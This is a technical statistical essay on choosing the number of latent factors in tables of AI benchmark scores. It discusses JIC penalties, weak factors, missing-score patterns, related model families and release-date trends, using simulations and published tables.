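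*Factor pre-training in Bayesian multivariate logistic models* (2024) replaced the full joint fit with a faster approximation, and JIC selected the right number of factors in every simulation in the paper.

### Why the shape of the table matters

Chen and Li trace the pattern to their error bound, which is the same for a 100 by 100 table and a 500 by 100 table, even though the actual error is larger in the square one. A penalty based on the bound is therefore too small for square tables and too large for long ones. They leave the development of a shape-dependent penalty to future work.

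We can estimate the size of the effect with a rough calculation, which is our own heuristic and not a result of Chen and Li. It uses a standard result, also used by Zeng and colleagues, that the largest squared singular value of a large table of pure noise with variance one is about (√N + √J)². In the linear form, one spurious factor lowers the deviance by this amount, which we call the noise gain.

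Missing cells leave the noise gain roughly unchanged. With half the cells empty, there is less noise to fit, but the extra factor can fit each remaining score more closely, and these effects roughly cancel. The JIC penalty, however, falls because it depends on the number of filled cells. The table compares the noise gain with the penalty for the square simulations with equally strong factors.

| N = J | Cells filled | Noise gain | JIC penalty per factor | Over-selections in 100 runs |
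|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | all | 400 | 461 | 47 |
| 100 | half | 400 | 391 | 100 |
| 200 | all | 800 | 1,060 | 0 |
| 200 | half | 800 | 921 | 94 |
| 300 | all | 1,200 | 1,711 | 0 |
| 300 | half | 1,200 | 1,503 | 0 |

At N = J = 100 with half the cells missing, the heuristic estimate of the noise gain exceeds the penalty, and JIC always over-selected. But it also over-selected in two settings where the penalty was 15% larger than the estimate, so the true noise gain is evidently larger than the heuristic predicts for binary data. With N = J = 100 and complete data, about half the runs over-selected, so the typical spurious factor must have lowered the deviance by about 460, the size of the penalty, instead of the predicted 400. This is probably because a logistic fit can push predicted probabilities too close to 0 or 1, a problem linear fits don't have. In these simulations, JIC never over-selected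 when the penalty was at least 25% larger than the heuristic estimate.

For very small tables with linear scores, the heuristic errs in the other direction. Chen and Li simulated a linear model with 20 respondents, 10 tests and three factors. The noise gain of 58 exceeds the penalty of 46, so the heuristic predicts over-selection, but JIC over-selected in only 6 of 100 runs. The three factors and the intercepts already account for four patterns, so the remaining noise behaves more like a 16 by 6 table. The noise gain for a table that size is 42, below the penalty.

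The noise gain equals max(N, J) times (1 + √(min(N, J)/max(N, J)))². This multiplier is 4 for a square table and 2.1 when one side is five times the other, and it approaches 1 as the table becomes more lopsided. In a complete table, JIC's penalty multiplies max(N, J) by ln min(N, J), whatever the table's shape. The penalty first exceeds the noise gain at 55 rows in a square table and at 9 columns in a table with N = 5J.

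The same theory describes what happens to a real factor. Let s be its squared singular value divided by the variance of the errors. If s is larger than √(NJ), the factor lowers the deviance by about

s + N + J + NJ/s

At s = √(NJ) this equals the noise gain, so a weaker factor does not stand out from the noise. For right-or-wrong items, we can approximate s by multiplying the squared singular value by the average of P(1 − P), and by the fill rate if cells are missing.

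This accounts for the 98 failures in the 500 by 100 table. The weak factor there has a squared singular value of about 14,200, and P(1 − P) averages about 0.14, so s is about 2,000 with complete data and 1,000 with half the cells missing. The factor lowers the deviance by about 2,625 in the first case and 1,650 in the second, against penalties of 2,303 and 1,956, so JIC should usually keep the factor in the complete table and drop it in the half-empty one. It kept the factor in 90 runs with the complete table and 2 with the half-empty one.

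### A real table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) assembles 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, an average of 19.6 scores per benchmark. The JIC penalty per factor is therefore 133 · ln 19.6 = 396, while the noise gain is about 428. The next table compares this with the two item-level tables from earlier sections, which have every cell filled.

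| Table | Noise gain | JIC penalty per factor | Penalty ÷ noise gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 models × 133 benchmarks, 2,604 scores | 428 | 396 | 0.9 |
| The same table with every cell filled | 428 | 589 | 1.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 134 × 500 | 1,152 | 2,449 | 2.1 |
| MMLU-Pro, 48 × 12,257 | 13,839 | 47,449 | 3.4 |

In the table of published scores, a factor that fits only noise could lower JIC. The noise gain is still 416 after allowing for two real factors and the intercepts. If JIC kept falling as factors were added for this table, that would therefore be weak evidence that the extra factors exist. In the item-level tables, however, the penalties are far above the noise gain and may exclude weak factors that are real.

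Benchmark averages, unlike right-or-wrong items, require the analyst to estimate the error variance from the largest candidate model. With five factors, that model has about 1,190 free parameters for 2,604 scores, so its average squared residual could be half the true error variance or less. Using that average as the variance estimate would inflate every fall in deviance and raise the noise gain from 428 to about 800. The analyst can reduce this problem by dividing the sum of squared residuals by the number of scores minus the number of free parameters.

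The table also fails the size condition in Theorem 1. The left side, n/(ln n)², is 42, and the right side, 84 · ln 217, is 452. Filling every cell would raise the left side only to 129. A complete square table would need about 1,870 rows and 1,870 columns to meet the condition.

But the condition is sufficient, not necessary. The simulated 300 by 300 table with half its cells missing also fails it, by 392 to 1,919, yet JIC was right in all 100 runs. The comparison of penalty and noise gain is a better warning for the 84 by 133 table, although it assumes that error variances are equal and cells are missing at random, and neither is true of a public collection of scores.

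### Weak and narrow factors

A factor can be real and important for a few tests but too weak for the criterion to detect. Suppose a factor with variance one has a loading of a on m tests and zero on all the others. Its squared singular value is about N · m · a². Adding models increases this value, but adding tests of other abilities does not.

In a complete 84 by 133 table with an error variance of one, a factor needs a strength of about 339 to lower the deviance by more than the penalty of 589, so m · a² must be at least 4. A factor with a loading of 1 accounts for as much variance as random error on the benchmarks it affects. If it affects only three benchmarks, its strength is 252, and JIC would probably leave it out. With a loading of 0.5, a factor would have to affect about 16 benchmarks to be strong enough.

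Enlarging the battery can make this worse. If evaluators add another 133 benchmarks that don't involve this ability, the penalty doubles to 1,179, while the factor's strength stays at 252. Adding three more benchmarks that measure the ability would double the factor's strength and barely change the penalty.

The gaps in the real table make narrow abilities even harder to find. The evidence for a factor shared by the three benchmarks comes from models with scores on at least two of them. If the filled cells, which make up 23.3% of the table, were spread at random, only about 12 of the 84 models would have those scores.

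A similar calculation applies to single items, which carry less information because P(1 − P) is at most 1/4. In the complete SWE-bench Verified table, a skill with a loading of 1 would have to affect more than 50 of the 500 problems for JIC to count it.

The Eysenck questionnaire's four-question factor about impulsive decisions, which JIC left out, is probably an example. Adding it lowered the joint deviance by 2,658, well above the heuristic noise gain of 1,413. Even if binary answers increase the noise gain by a quarter, much of that fall remains unexplained. The factor may well reflect something real, even if only that the four questions nearly paraphrase one another.

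Economists have studied the same problem in large tables of prices and returns. *Identifying and exploiting alpha in linear asset pricing models* (2024) measures a factor's strength by how many variables it affects. Applied to J tests, a factor that affects about J^α of them is strong if α = 1, semi-strong if α is between ½ and 1, and weak if α is ½ or less. For 133 benchmarks, J^½ is about 12, so abilities that affect a dozen benchmarks or fewer would count as weak. Strong factors appear to be rare in finance. Of 144 factors that researchers had proposed for stock returns, only a handful besides the overall market came close to being strong.

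A factor can also be weak because it affects many tests only slightly. *Factor Strength Estimation in Vector and Matrix Time Series Factor Models* (2024) distinguishes these widespread factors from local ones, such as a factor that moves only one industry's shares, and finds signs of the widespread kind in New York taxi data. The squared singular value does not distinguish between them. A factor with a loading of 1 on three benchmarks has the same strength as one with a loading of 0.2 on 75 benchmarks.

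How weak a factor a method can count depends on the method and its assumptions. *TransPCA for Large-dimensional Factor Analysis with Weak Factors* (2025) proves that a method based on ratios of eigenvalues works if α is above ½ for the weakest factor. Chen and Li's condition is milder in theory. If N and J grow in proportion, any α above zero is enough, because J^α eventually outgrows the logarithm in the penalty. But this can take a very large table, since for α = ¼, J^α overtakes ln J only when there are about 5,500 tests.

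A smaller penalty would allow weaker factors to be found, as long as they stand out from the noise. In the complete 84 by 133 table, factors do so once their strength exceeds √(84 · 133) = 106, well below the 339 that JIC requires. *Consistent model selection in the spiked Wigner model via AIC-type criteria* (2023) describes earlier work that used random matrix theory to tune AIC's penalty so that it could count factors just above this kind of threshold. Such a penalty leaves little margin for unequal or correlated errors, which public benchmark scores probably have.

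A better penalty doesn't help below the threshold. *Estimating Number of Factors by Adjusted Eigenvalues Thresholding* (2019) proves that no method that looks for a gap in the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix can reliably count factors there. *How well can we learn large factor models without assuming strong factors?* (2019) calls counting weak factors "quite difficult (if not impossible)" and instead examines what an analyst can still infer when the number is uncertain.

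Some researchers do not consider it a failure to miss weak factors. *Spectral norm bounds for high-dimensional realized covariance matrices* (2023) aims to count only the sufficiently strong factors, arguing that only these are relevant in practice. Freyaldenhoven (2022), in *Factor models with local factors*, works out which factors affect enough variables to be economically important and designs estimators to count them.

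That is reasonable for someone who wants a short summary of a battery, but less so for an evaluator who cares about one narrow ability, such as knowledge of biological hazards, that only two or three of the 133 benchmarks test. If JIC selects two factors for the whole battery, the evaluator can't conclude that general ability determines the hazard scores, because a separate ability that affects so few benchmarks could exist without changing the result.

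## Missing scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos started with 4,493 scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks, which filled 7.6% of the cells. They then removed the emptiest rows and columns, leaving the table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, which is 23.3% full. JIC's theory allows for very sparse tables, but only with certain kinds of gaps. Other kinds can hide a factor completely, however large the table is.

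### How a public score table gets its gaps

Zeng and Papailiopoulos built their table to develop BenchPress, a tool that predicts missing benchmark scores. They started with a few recent models and collected every score in the developers' announcements, system cards, technical reports and model pages. These documents usually include scores for some competitors, so they added each newly mentioned model to the list and repeated the search until they found no new models. They then searched public leaderboards for more scores.

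A table made this way contains only the scores that developers and leaderboards chose to report. Scores are more often missing for less popular models on obscure benchmarks than for popular models on popular ones. Newer and older models often have scores on different benchmarks.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos next merged near-duplicates, such as one model run at several reasoning settings, which left 181 models and 304 benchmarks. They then kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least 8. Removing a benchmark also removes a score from every model tested on it, which can leave some of those models with fewer than 15, so they repeated the filter until it removed nothing more.

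The table shows the results they would have got with other minimums. We calculated the last column, which compares JIC's penalty per factor with the noise gain. The noise gain is our rough estimate of how much a spurious factor lowers the deviance.

| Minimum scores per model | Minimum scores per benchmark | Models × benchmarks | Scores | Fill rate | Penalty ÷ noise gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
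| none | none | 181 × 304 | 4,177 | 7.6% | 0.83 |
| 10 | 8 | 130 × 141 | 3,201 | 17.5% | 0.81 |
| 10 | 12 | 124 × 104 | 2,795 | 21.7% | 0.85 |
| 10 | 16 | 112 × 70 | 2,246 | 28.6% | 0.94 |
| 15 | 8 | 84 × 133 | 2,604 | 23.3% | 0.92 |
| 15 | 12 | 61 × 81 | 1,811 | 36.7% | 0.89 |
| 15 | 16 | 53 × 53 | 1,337 | 47.6% | 0.81 |
| 20 | 8 | 49 × 110 | 1,885 | 35.0% | 1.02 |
| 20 | 12 | 41 × 69 | 1,353 | 47.8% | 0.95 |

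With minimums of 20 and 16, the filter removes everything.

A stricter filter gives a fuller table but does little to prevent over-selection. None of these tables comes close to the ratio of 1.25 that was enough to prevent it in the simulations. A stricter filter removes scores along with the gaps, so the average number of scores used in the penalty stays between 17 and 25 in the filtered tables.

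The filter also changes which models and abilities the analyst studies. The 53 by 53 table covers about a sixth of the 304 benchmarks. If only rarely used benchmarks test some ability, the filter removes that ability from the analysis. The remaining models are those that developers and leaderboards tested most, and they may differ in fewer ways than the models in the full set do.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that the filter made little difference to the accuracy of their predictions. The median error was 4.9 points without a filter and between 3.8 and 4.8 points with one. But they used the same two-factor predictor every time, so this comparison doesn't show whether the best number of factors changes.

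More data has not filled the gaps so far. By August 2026 the collection had grown to 283 models and 712 benchmarks, but the share of cells filled had fallen to 4.3%. The same filter now leaves 129 models and 253 benchmarks, with 15.0% of cells filled. The filtered table has almost three times as many cells as before, but the average benchmark still has about 19 scores. The error bound in Theorem 1 depends on this average, so by that measure estimates from the larger table are no more accurate than those from the smaller one.

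### Which gaps the theory allows

Chen and Li give each cell its own probability of being filled. Their first condition, ignorable missingness, is that whether a cell is filled does not depend on the score it would hold, given the model's factors and the test's parameters. The scores in the filled cells then follow the same factor model as they would in a complete table.

This condition allows quite uneven coverage. Evaluators can test strong models more often than weak ones, or use easy tests more often than hard ones, because the factor model already includes ability and difficulty. In the simulations where missing scores depended on the first factor, the chance that a cell was filled ranged from about 12% to 88%.

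The proof also assumes that cells are filled independently, given the same parameters. This is a simplification for public scores, since a single system card can fill 40 cells in one row.

The second condition, on coverage, is that the weakest factor's strength must grow faster than K* · max(N, J) · p_max/p_min² (Theorem 4). Here p_min is the smallest chance that any cell holds a score, and p_max is the largest average chance in any row or column. The smallest chance matters because a fitted table can have large errors in cells that almost never hold a score and still lose little likelihood.

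Two tables with the same fill rate can differ greatly on this condition. If every cell has a 23.25% chance of being filled, p_max/p_min² is 4.3. In a second table, half the models and half the tests are popular. A popular model has a 60% chance of a score on a popular test, an obscure model has a 3% chance on an obscure test, and the other combinations have a 15% chance. The overall fill rate is still 23.25%, but p_max is 37.5% and p_min is 3%, so p_max/p_min² is 417. The theorem therefore requires a factor almost 100 times as strong for the second table.

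The requirement may be much too strict in practice. In the simulations where gaps depended on the first factor, p_max/p_min² was about 62, compared with 2 for random gaps, but the results hardly differed. A few poorly covered cells may do no harm if the rest of the table determines their values. But if some cells have no chance of being filled, p_min is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee, however large the table is.

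### Four causes of gaps

Stanford AIMS Lab lists four common reasons for gaps in AI score tables: age, cost, availability and selection. It says all four violate the missing-at-random assumption behind most methods for filling gaps. JIC's conditions are different, and some of these gaps satisfy them.

Cost is the least troublesome reason for missing scores. Evaluators run expensive models on fewer benchmarks, but they know the price before they see the score. The price may depend on the model's size and therefore on its ability, which the theory allows. The gaps are ignorable as long as every model has some chance of being run on every benchmark.

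Suppose an evaluator runs an expensive test only on models that did well on a cheap screening test. Whether a model has a score on the expensive test then depends on its screening score, including that score's random error. Chen and Li's proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the pattern of missing scores is independent of all the scores. The missing scores still count as missing at random in the usual statistical sense, because the screening score is in the table.

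Retired benchmarks cause a coverage problem. When models approach the maximum score on a benchmark, evaluators replace it with a harder one and may never test the older models on it. Release dates then largely determine which scores exist. These dates are related to ability but not to the random error in a score, so the gaps can be ignorable. However, the chance that a score exists may be close to zero for a new model on an old test and for an old model on a new test. LiveCodeBench avoids half of this problem because its newest models were also tested on the problems given to older ones.

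Some models can't be tested on some benchmarks. Outside evaluators can't run a closed model on a benchmark that requires a local copy, and a text-only model can't answer questions about images. These cells can never be filled, so p_min is zero. Giving text-only models a zero on every image test would be worse than leaving the cells empty, because the zeros would create a strong factor for whether a model accepts images.

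Selective publication can break the first condition, depending on whether the developer decides to omit a score before or after seeing it. The table has the same empty cell either way. If the developer skips a test because the model is generally weak at that kind of task, the omission depends on the model's factors and the gap is ignorable. But if the developer runs the test and withholds a disappointing score, the omission depends on the score itself and the gap is non-ignorable.

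Suppose the random error in a score has a standard deviation of 5 points and a developer publishes only scores with a positive error. The published scores are then 4 points too high on average. If every developer did this on every test, the intercepts would rise by 4 points and the number of factors wouldn't change.

But suppose only some developers do it, and they supply half of the published scores on 40 of the tests. Their models then score 4 points too high on those tests, which looks like an ability the models share. If each test has 20 published scores, this false factor has a strength of about 127 in units of the error variance, just above the 106 at which a factor begins to stand out from noise in an 84 by 133 table.

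Withholding scores can also hide a real factor, because a narrow weakness may be visible only in the scores that developers leave out. Chen and Li note that an analyst may need a second statistical model, of how the chance of a gap depends on the score, to account for non-ignorable gaps. The published table can't confirm such a model, because the scores that would test it are missing. But an analyst could fit the factor model to developers' published scores and compare its predictions with the results when outside evaluators fill some of the empty cells. If those results are consistently lower than predicted, developers have probably been withholding poor scores.

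### When two numbers of factors fit equally well

Suppose models P and Q took only the mathematics tests, and models R and S took only the factual recall tests. The table shows how far each score is from the test's average.

| | Algebra | Geometry | History | Geography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 8 | 4 | – | – |
| Model Q | −8 | −4 | – | – |
| Model R | – | – | 8 | 4 |
| Model S | – | – | −8 | −4 |

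One factor reproduces every score if the four tests have loadings of 8, 4, 8 and 4 and the four models have factor values of 1, −1, 1 and −1. Two separate factors also reproduce every score. The maths factor has loadings of 8, 4, 0 and 0, and the recall factor has loadings of 0, 0, 8 and 4. With two factors, P has a maths value of 1 and could have any recall value.

The two versions have the same deviance, so JIC selects the one-factor version, which has the smaller penalty. Adding more models and tests to each group doesn't help, because the deviances stay equal. If the scores contained random error, a second factor could lower the deviance only by fitting that error.

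JIC's result here means that one factor is enough to describe the scores in the table, not that maths and recall are the same ability. The one-factor model also doesn't determine the missing scores. If we reversed the signs of the history and geography loadings and of the factor values for R and S, every filled cell would stay the same, but the prediction for P on history would change from 8 points above average to 8 points below.

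The same thing happens with more factors. If one group of scores needs three factors and the other needs two, three are enough to reproduce both, but the true number could be as high as five. Such gaps can make a battery look simpler than it is.

We can use the models that took all four tests to determine whether a single factor lies behind both maths and recall. For each of these models, we work out a maths value and a recall value and plot one against the other. If there is only one factor, the points fall on a straight line. One or two points almost always fit on a line, so it takes at least three models to rule out a single factor. With random error it takes many more, and they need to differ enough from one another for us to see whether the points depart from the line.

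### The two Open LLM Leaderboards

The Open LLM Leaderboard has gaps like these. Its first version used six benchmarks, including HellaSwag and GSM8K. When models began to score too well, the organisers replaced all six with harder ones, including MATH and BBH. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* combines 168 models from the first version with 215 from the second. Of the 285 distinct models, 98 appear in both versions, 70 only in the first, and 117 only in the second.

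If every model has all six scores from each version it appears in, the combined table is 67% full. But without the 98 models that appear in both versions, the table would split into two separate blocks, and we could not tell from the scores whether the two versions measured the same abilities.

A group of 98 models is large enough to be useful. If a skill from the first version and one from the second had a true correlation of 0.8, and each version measured its skill accurately, the estimated correlation would have a standard error of about 0.04. The analyst could easily tell that the correlation was below 1, and therefore that the skills were separate. This would be harder if the 98 models were unusually similar, for example because most were about the same size.

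The framework can also link the versions through model families, because it assumes that all the models in a family, such as Llama 3, share a set of unobserved strengths. The data contain 170 distinct families, with 75 in the first version and 146 in the second, so 51 appear in both. A family can link the versions even if different members were tested on each one, but only if the assumption is right.

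The framework, which selected four skills from this combined table, treats the gaps as ignorable. According to the paper, the overlap may reduce the effect of the block pattern, but bias is still possible if the gaps depend on the missing scores themselves.

### Counting only the scores that exist

The simplest remedy is to keep only a part of the table that has no gaps. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that these complete blocks were very small in the BenchPress table. The largest block with 4 benchmarks had 42 models, the largest with 7 had 11, and the largest with 13 had 6. Such blocks have either too few benchmarks to look for many factors or too few models to estimate them.

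Another remedy is to keep the gaps and change the penalty. The ordinary BIC uses the total number of models as its sample size, even for a test that only a few of them took. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2022), in *Choosing the number of factors in factor analysis with incomplete data*, propose a hierarchical BIC that uses the number of scores on each test instead:

HBIC = D + Σ_j q_j ln N_j

D is the marginal deviance for the filled cells, N_j is the number of models with a score on test j, and q_j is the number of parameters for that test (its intercept, error variance and loadings). The formula uses N_j because only models with a score on a test help to estimate that test's parameters.

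If the share of missing scores on each test stays fixed as the number of models grows, the difference between the BIC and HBIC penalties doesn't grow. For a test with only a quarter of its scores present, the difference is ln 4, or 1.39, per parameter. Zhao and colleagues therefore conclude that HBIC is consistent whenever BIC is. The difference can still matter in a table of ordinary size.

The simulated data had 400 observations of 40 variables with six factors. Scores were deleted at random, mostly from half of the variables. The table shows how often each criterion selected six factors in 100 runs.

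| Cells filled | AIC | BIC | Consistent AIC | HBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 64% | 70 | 100 | 88 | 100 |
| 62% | 62 | 95 | 57 | 98 |
| 60% | 56 | 67 | 21 | 89 |

When AIC was wrong, it always chose too many factors, while the other criteria always chose too few. BIC got much worse when the overall fill rate fell only slightly, from 64% to 60%. At 60%, some variables had only about a quarter of their values, but BIC still penalised their loadings as if all 400 were present. HBIC did better, but even the sparsest table it was tested on was far fuller than the BenchPress table.

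For tables with more tests than models, JIC makes nearly the same correction as HBIC, because its penalty uses the average number of scores per test. HBIC's penalty per factor is about the sum of the logarithms of each test's number of scores, which can't be larger than JIC's penalty. In the 84 by 133 table, the penalty per factor is about 589 for BIC and 396 for JIC. If half the tests had 8 scores each and half had 31, it would be about 367 for HBIC.

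Despite the similarity, JIC's guarantee doesn't extend to HBIC, because HBIC uses the marginal likelihood and its theory assumes a fixed number of tests. Zhao and colleagues also assume that scores are missing at random, so a gap may depend on the row's observed scores but not on its missing ones. This allows the screening test described above. JIC's theory, unlike HBIC's, allows gaps that depend on a model's factors in ways that its available scores don't reveal.

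### Weighting by the chance of a score

Changing the penalty doesn't correct for uneven coverage when the analyst estimates the factors. Xiong and Pelger (2019), in *Large Dimensional Latent Factor Modeling with Missing Observations*, do this for the linear form. In terms of a score table, their method works as follows:

1. For each pair of tests, estimate the covariance from the models that took both.
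2. Apply principal component analysis to the resulting covariance matrix to find the loadings.
3. Estimate each model's factor values by regressing its available scores on those loadings.

If an analyst knows the probability that each cell was filled, they can also weight the scores in the third step by the inverse of that probability. A score with a 50% chance of being present gets a weight of 2, and one with a 3% chance gets a weight of about 33. This makes the available scores resemble a random sample of all the scores, but a few scores with large weights can make the estimates unstable. Xiong and Pelger find that the weighted version is usually less precise, though it can be more robust if part of the model is wrong.

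Their conditions are harder to meet in AI score tables than in the economic data they had in mind. The conditions allow the gaps to depend on the tests' loadings or on the models' factors, but not on both. Gaps in public scores probably depend on both, since popular models are run on popular tests. The number of models shared by each pair of tests must also grow in proportion to the size of the table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that pairs of benchmarks in the BenchPress table often share only 5 to 12 models.

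Weighting can't repair the worst gaps either. A cell with no chance of being filled has no usable weight. If developers withhold poor results, the chance that a score is reported depends on the score itself, which the analyst can't see when it's missing.

Xiong and Pelger also assume that the analyst knows the number of factors. They suggest estimating it with a standard method such as Bai and Ng's criteria, which assume a complete table. Xiong and Pelger's weights therefore improve the estimates of the factors, but the analyst has to count the factors with another method, such as the one by Zeng, Zeng and Zhu that adapts to missing data.

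### Why filling the gaps first can be circular

Filling the gaps with estimates lets an analyst apply a method made for complete tables, but the number of factors in the filled table then depends partly on how the analyst filled it.

Filling gaps with each test's average can create a false factor. Suppose one factor produced all the scores, with no random error. Half of the models took every test, and the rest all skipped the same half of the tests. After centring, the filled gaps are zeros, so the second group appears not to vary on the tests it skipped. One pattern can no longer describe both groups. If the two groups vary equally and the two sets of tests have equally large loadings, a second pattern accounts for 13% of the variation in the filled table.

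Matrix completion fits a small number of factors to the filled cells and uses them to predict the rest. BenchPress does this with two factors, after allowing for each model's and each benchmark's average. But the analyst has to choose the number of factors before making the predictions. If the analyst then replaces the whole table with the fitted values, the new table will have exactly the number of factors the analyst chose.

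Keeping the real scores and filling only the gaps is better, but it still favours the number of factors used to fill them. In the 84 by 133 table, 8,568 of the 11,172 cells would hold predictions. If the scores had a third factor, a two-factor completion would leave it out of those cells. It would appear only in the 23.3% of cells with real scores, so its singular value would fall to about 23% of its full size and its square to about 5%. The first two factors would keep roughly their full size, so the third would look negligible next to them.

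JIC's penalty would also be too large, because the criterion would treat the 8,568 predictions as if they were scores.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos avoid this circularity in their evidence for two factors. They compare how well models with different numbers of factors predict scores they had hidden, and they check the result on complete blocks of the table. They use the completed table only to interpret the two factors. JIC also avoids the circularity, because it calculates the deviance only from cells with real scores.

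## Related models and overlapping tests

JIC's proof assumes that scores are independent given the models' factor values and the tests' parameters. In public score tables, many models share an ancestor, and many tests share questions or a grader. Both kinds of overlap can add to the count factors that aren't abilities.

### Shared ability and shared errors

Related models can violate the assumption by sharing error, meaning that they get the same questions right or wrong for reasons other than ability. If a base model learned the wrong date for a treaty, its fine-tunes, which are copies trained further, will probably all get a question about that date wrong, however good they are at history. If the base model saw a test question during training, its fine-tunes may all get that question right. Similar abilities alone don't violate the assumption, because JIC gives each model its own factor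 values, and two models' values can be similar.

Successive releases by one developer can share errors because developers reuse data and training methods. Models from different developers are not fully separate either. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that they all learn from overlapping collections of internet text.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call this problem pseudo-replication. They studied 4,287 submissions to the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, many of them fine-tunes, merges or compressed copies of a few base models. Their coarsest grouping has 54 families, with an average of 79 models each.

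Weights can show that two models are related even when their names don't. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compared 21 public models with the same architecture, Llama-7B. They descend from only six models trained from scratch, and some are fine-tunes of fine-tunes. The paper's statistical tests, which use the models' internals, reliably distinguished related pairs from unrelated ones. A model can also have more than one parent, because merging averages the weights of several models. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) maps lineages of this kind among the descendants of Qwen 2.5-7B.

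### How many models a table really contains

Suppose a table has 200 models from 20 families of ten. If two members of a family have scores that correlate at ρ on every test, the table estimates the correlations between tests about as precisely as this number of unrelated models would:

N / (1 + (g − 1)ρ²)

Here g is the family size. The 200 models are equivalent to 62 unrelated models when ρ = 0.5, 24 when ρ = 0.9, and 20 when ρ = 1.

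Information criteria use the nominal number of models, including any copies. For random error with variance one in 20 unrelated models and 10,000 items, a spurious factor in the linear form lowers the deviance by about 10,900. JIC's penalty is 10,000 · ln 20 = 30,000, so JIC correctly leaves the factor out. If the analyst enters every model ten times, the copies add no new information, but the fall in deviance grows tenfold to 109,000, while the penalty rises only to 10,000 · ln 200 = 53,000. JIC would then count random error as a factor and keep adding factors until it reached 19 or the largest number the analyst tried.

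Real relatives are not exact copies. Let r be the correlation between the errors of two models in the same family. When a table has far more items than models, a family's shared errors lower the deviance by about J(1 + (g − 1)r), and the penalty is J ln N. JIC therefore tends to count the family as a factor when

1 + (g − 1)r > ln N

For 200 models in families of ten, this happens once r reaches just under a half. For the leaderboard's 4,287 models in families of 79, a correlation of about 0.1 is enough. These are our own rough calculations, which assume the linear form with equal error variances.

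Bai and Ng's theory is less restrictive than Chen and Li's because it covers "approximate" factor models, in which errors may correlate weakly across both rows and columns. As the table grows, the sum of each model's error correlations with all the other models must stay bounded on average. Adding new families of ten satisfies this condition, because each model still has only nine relatives. However, the guarantee may take effect only in very large tables. If r is 0.9, the table needs about 9,000 models, by the formula above, before the penalty excludes the families.

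Strong clustering violates the condition. If the table grows because the same 20 families keep getting larger, each family's shared errors grow as fast as a real factor does. Any penalty that keeps real factors of that strength also keeps the extra factors these errors create, so the count stays too high however many models the evaluators add.

### Holding out uploaders

An analyst can check whether factors found in one group of models also help predict another group's scores. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, did this with five benchmarks, each with scores for 1,823 to 5,000 models. They split the models in half by owner (the account that uploaded the model), so that no owner appeared in both halves.

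Within each half, they set aside the models of about a quarter of the owners and fitted the factors to the rest. They estimated the held-out models' factor values from half of the items, then predicted those models' answers to the other half. They tried powers of two from 1 to 256 dimensions, as far as the table allowed, and chose the smallest number whose error was within one standard error of the best. The table gives the results for the two halves, first with a fast approximation based on singular values and then with a logistic factor model.

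| Benchmark | Items | Dimensions, approximation | Dimensions, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 64 and 32 | 32 and 32 |
| BBH | 5,761 | 128 and 128 | 128 and 128 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 128 and 128 | 64 and 64 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 16 and 64 | 16 and 16 |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 8 and 8 | 16 and 16 |

These numbers are surprisingly large for single benchmarks. WinoGrande only tests whether a model can tell which noun a pronoun refers to, which seems unlikely to take eight separate abilities. With the approximation, the error was still lowest at the largest number of dimensions tried in five of the ten halves, so the data may have more dimensions than were tried.

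Related models are one likely reason. Many owners upload fine-tunes of Llama or Qwen, so when one owner's models are held out, others with the same base model remain in the data used for fitting. A pattern of errors inherited from Llama therefore helps predict the held-out models too. The size of the tables also matters, since small patterns are easier to detect among thousands of models.

Zheng and Yang also found direct evidence of family errors. After adjusting for all the dimensions in the table, they estimated which items were still unusually easy or hard for each family. The median correlation of these estimates between the two halves was 0.31 to 0.59, depending on the benchmark. Two language models then labelled the content of the most affected items and of matched controls, without being told which were which. No type of content was reliably more common among the affected items. Some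 of these effects may reflect abilities that the labels were too coarse to capture, but an inherited quirk would produce the same result.

### Time as a general factor

Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything. If a table of scores includes models from several years, this alone can make unrelated abilities look like a single ability.

Suppose coding and mathematics scores are uncorrelated among models released in the same year, but both rise by the same amount from year to year. Each score has a variance of 3 between years and 1 within a year, for a total of 4. The covariance comes entirely from differences between years, so it is 3, and the correlation is 3/4 = 0.75.

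The factors a criterion counts then depend on the battery. If several tests measure coding and several others measure mathematics, there are two factors with or without the trend. The trend makes the first factor much larger but does not change the difference between coding and mathematics, so that difference's share of the variation in the two abilities falls from one half to one eighth. An information criterion can still detect the difference because it compares the factor's absolute strength with the random error, but an analyst who looks only at shares of variance may dismiss it.

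If every test measures a separate ability, however, the tests have only the year in common. A criterion would then correctly count one factor, time. With five such tests, this factor would account for 80% of the variation.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports correlations of about this size. Across 15 benchmarks, the median rank correlation between pairs was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. For normally distributed scores, the 0.75 in our example corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.73. We chose the example's variances for convenience, so the match is not evidence that time explains Epoch AI's result. But time could produce a correlation that high without any common ability.

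Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a long range of release dates tend to correlate more highly. One of its benchmarks, METR Time Horizons, includes models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task. Another, Fiction.liveBench, covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks. Some pairs of benchmarks share as few as five models, which makes their correlations imprecise.

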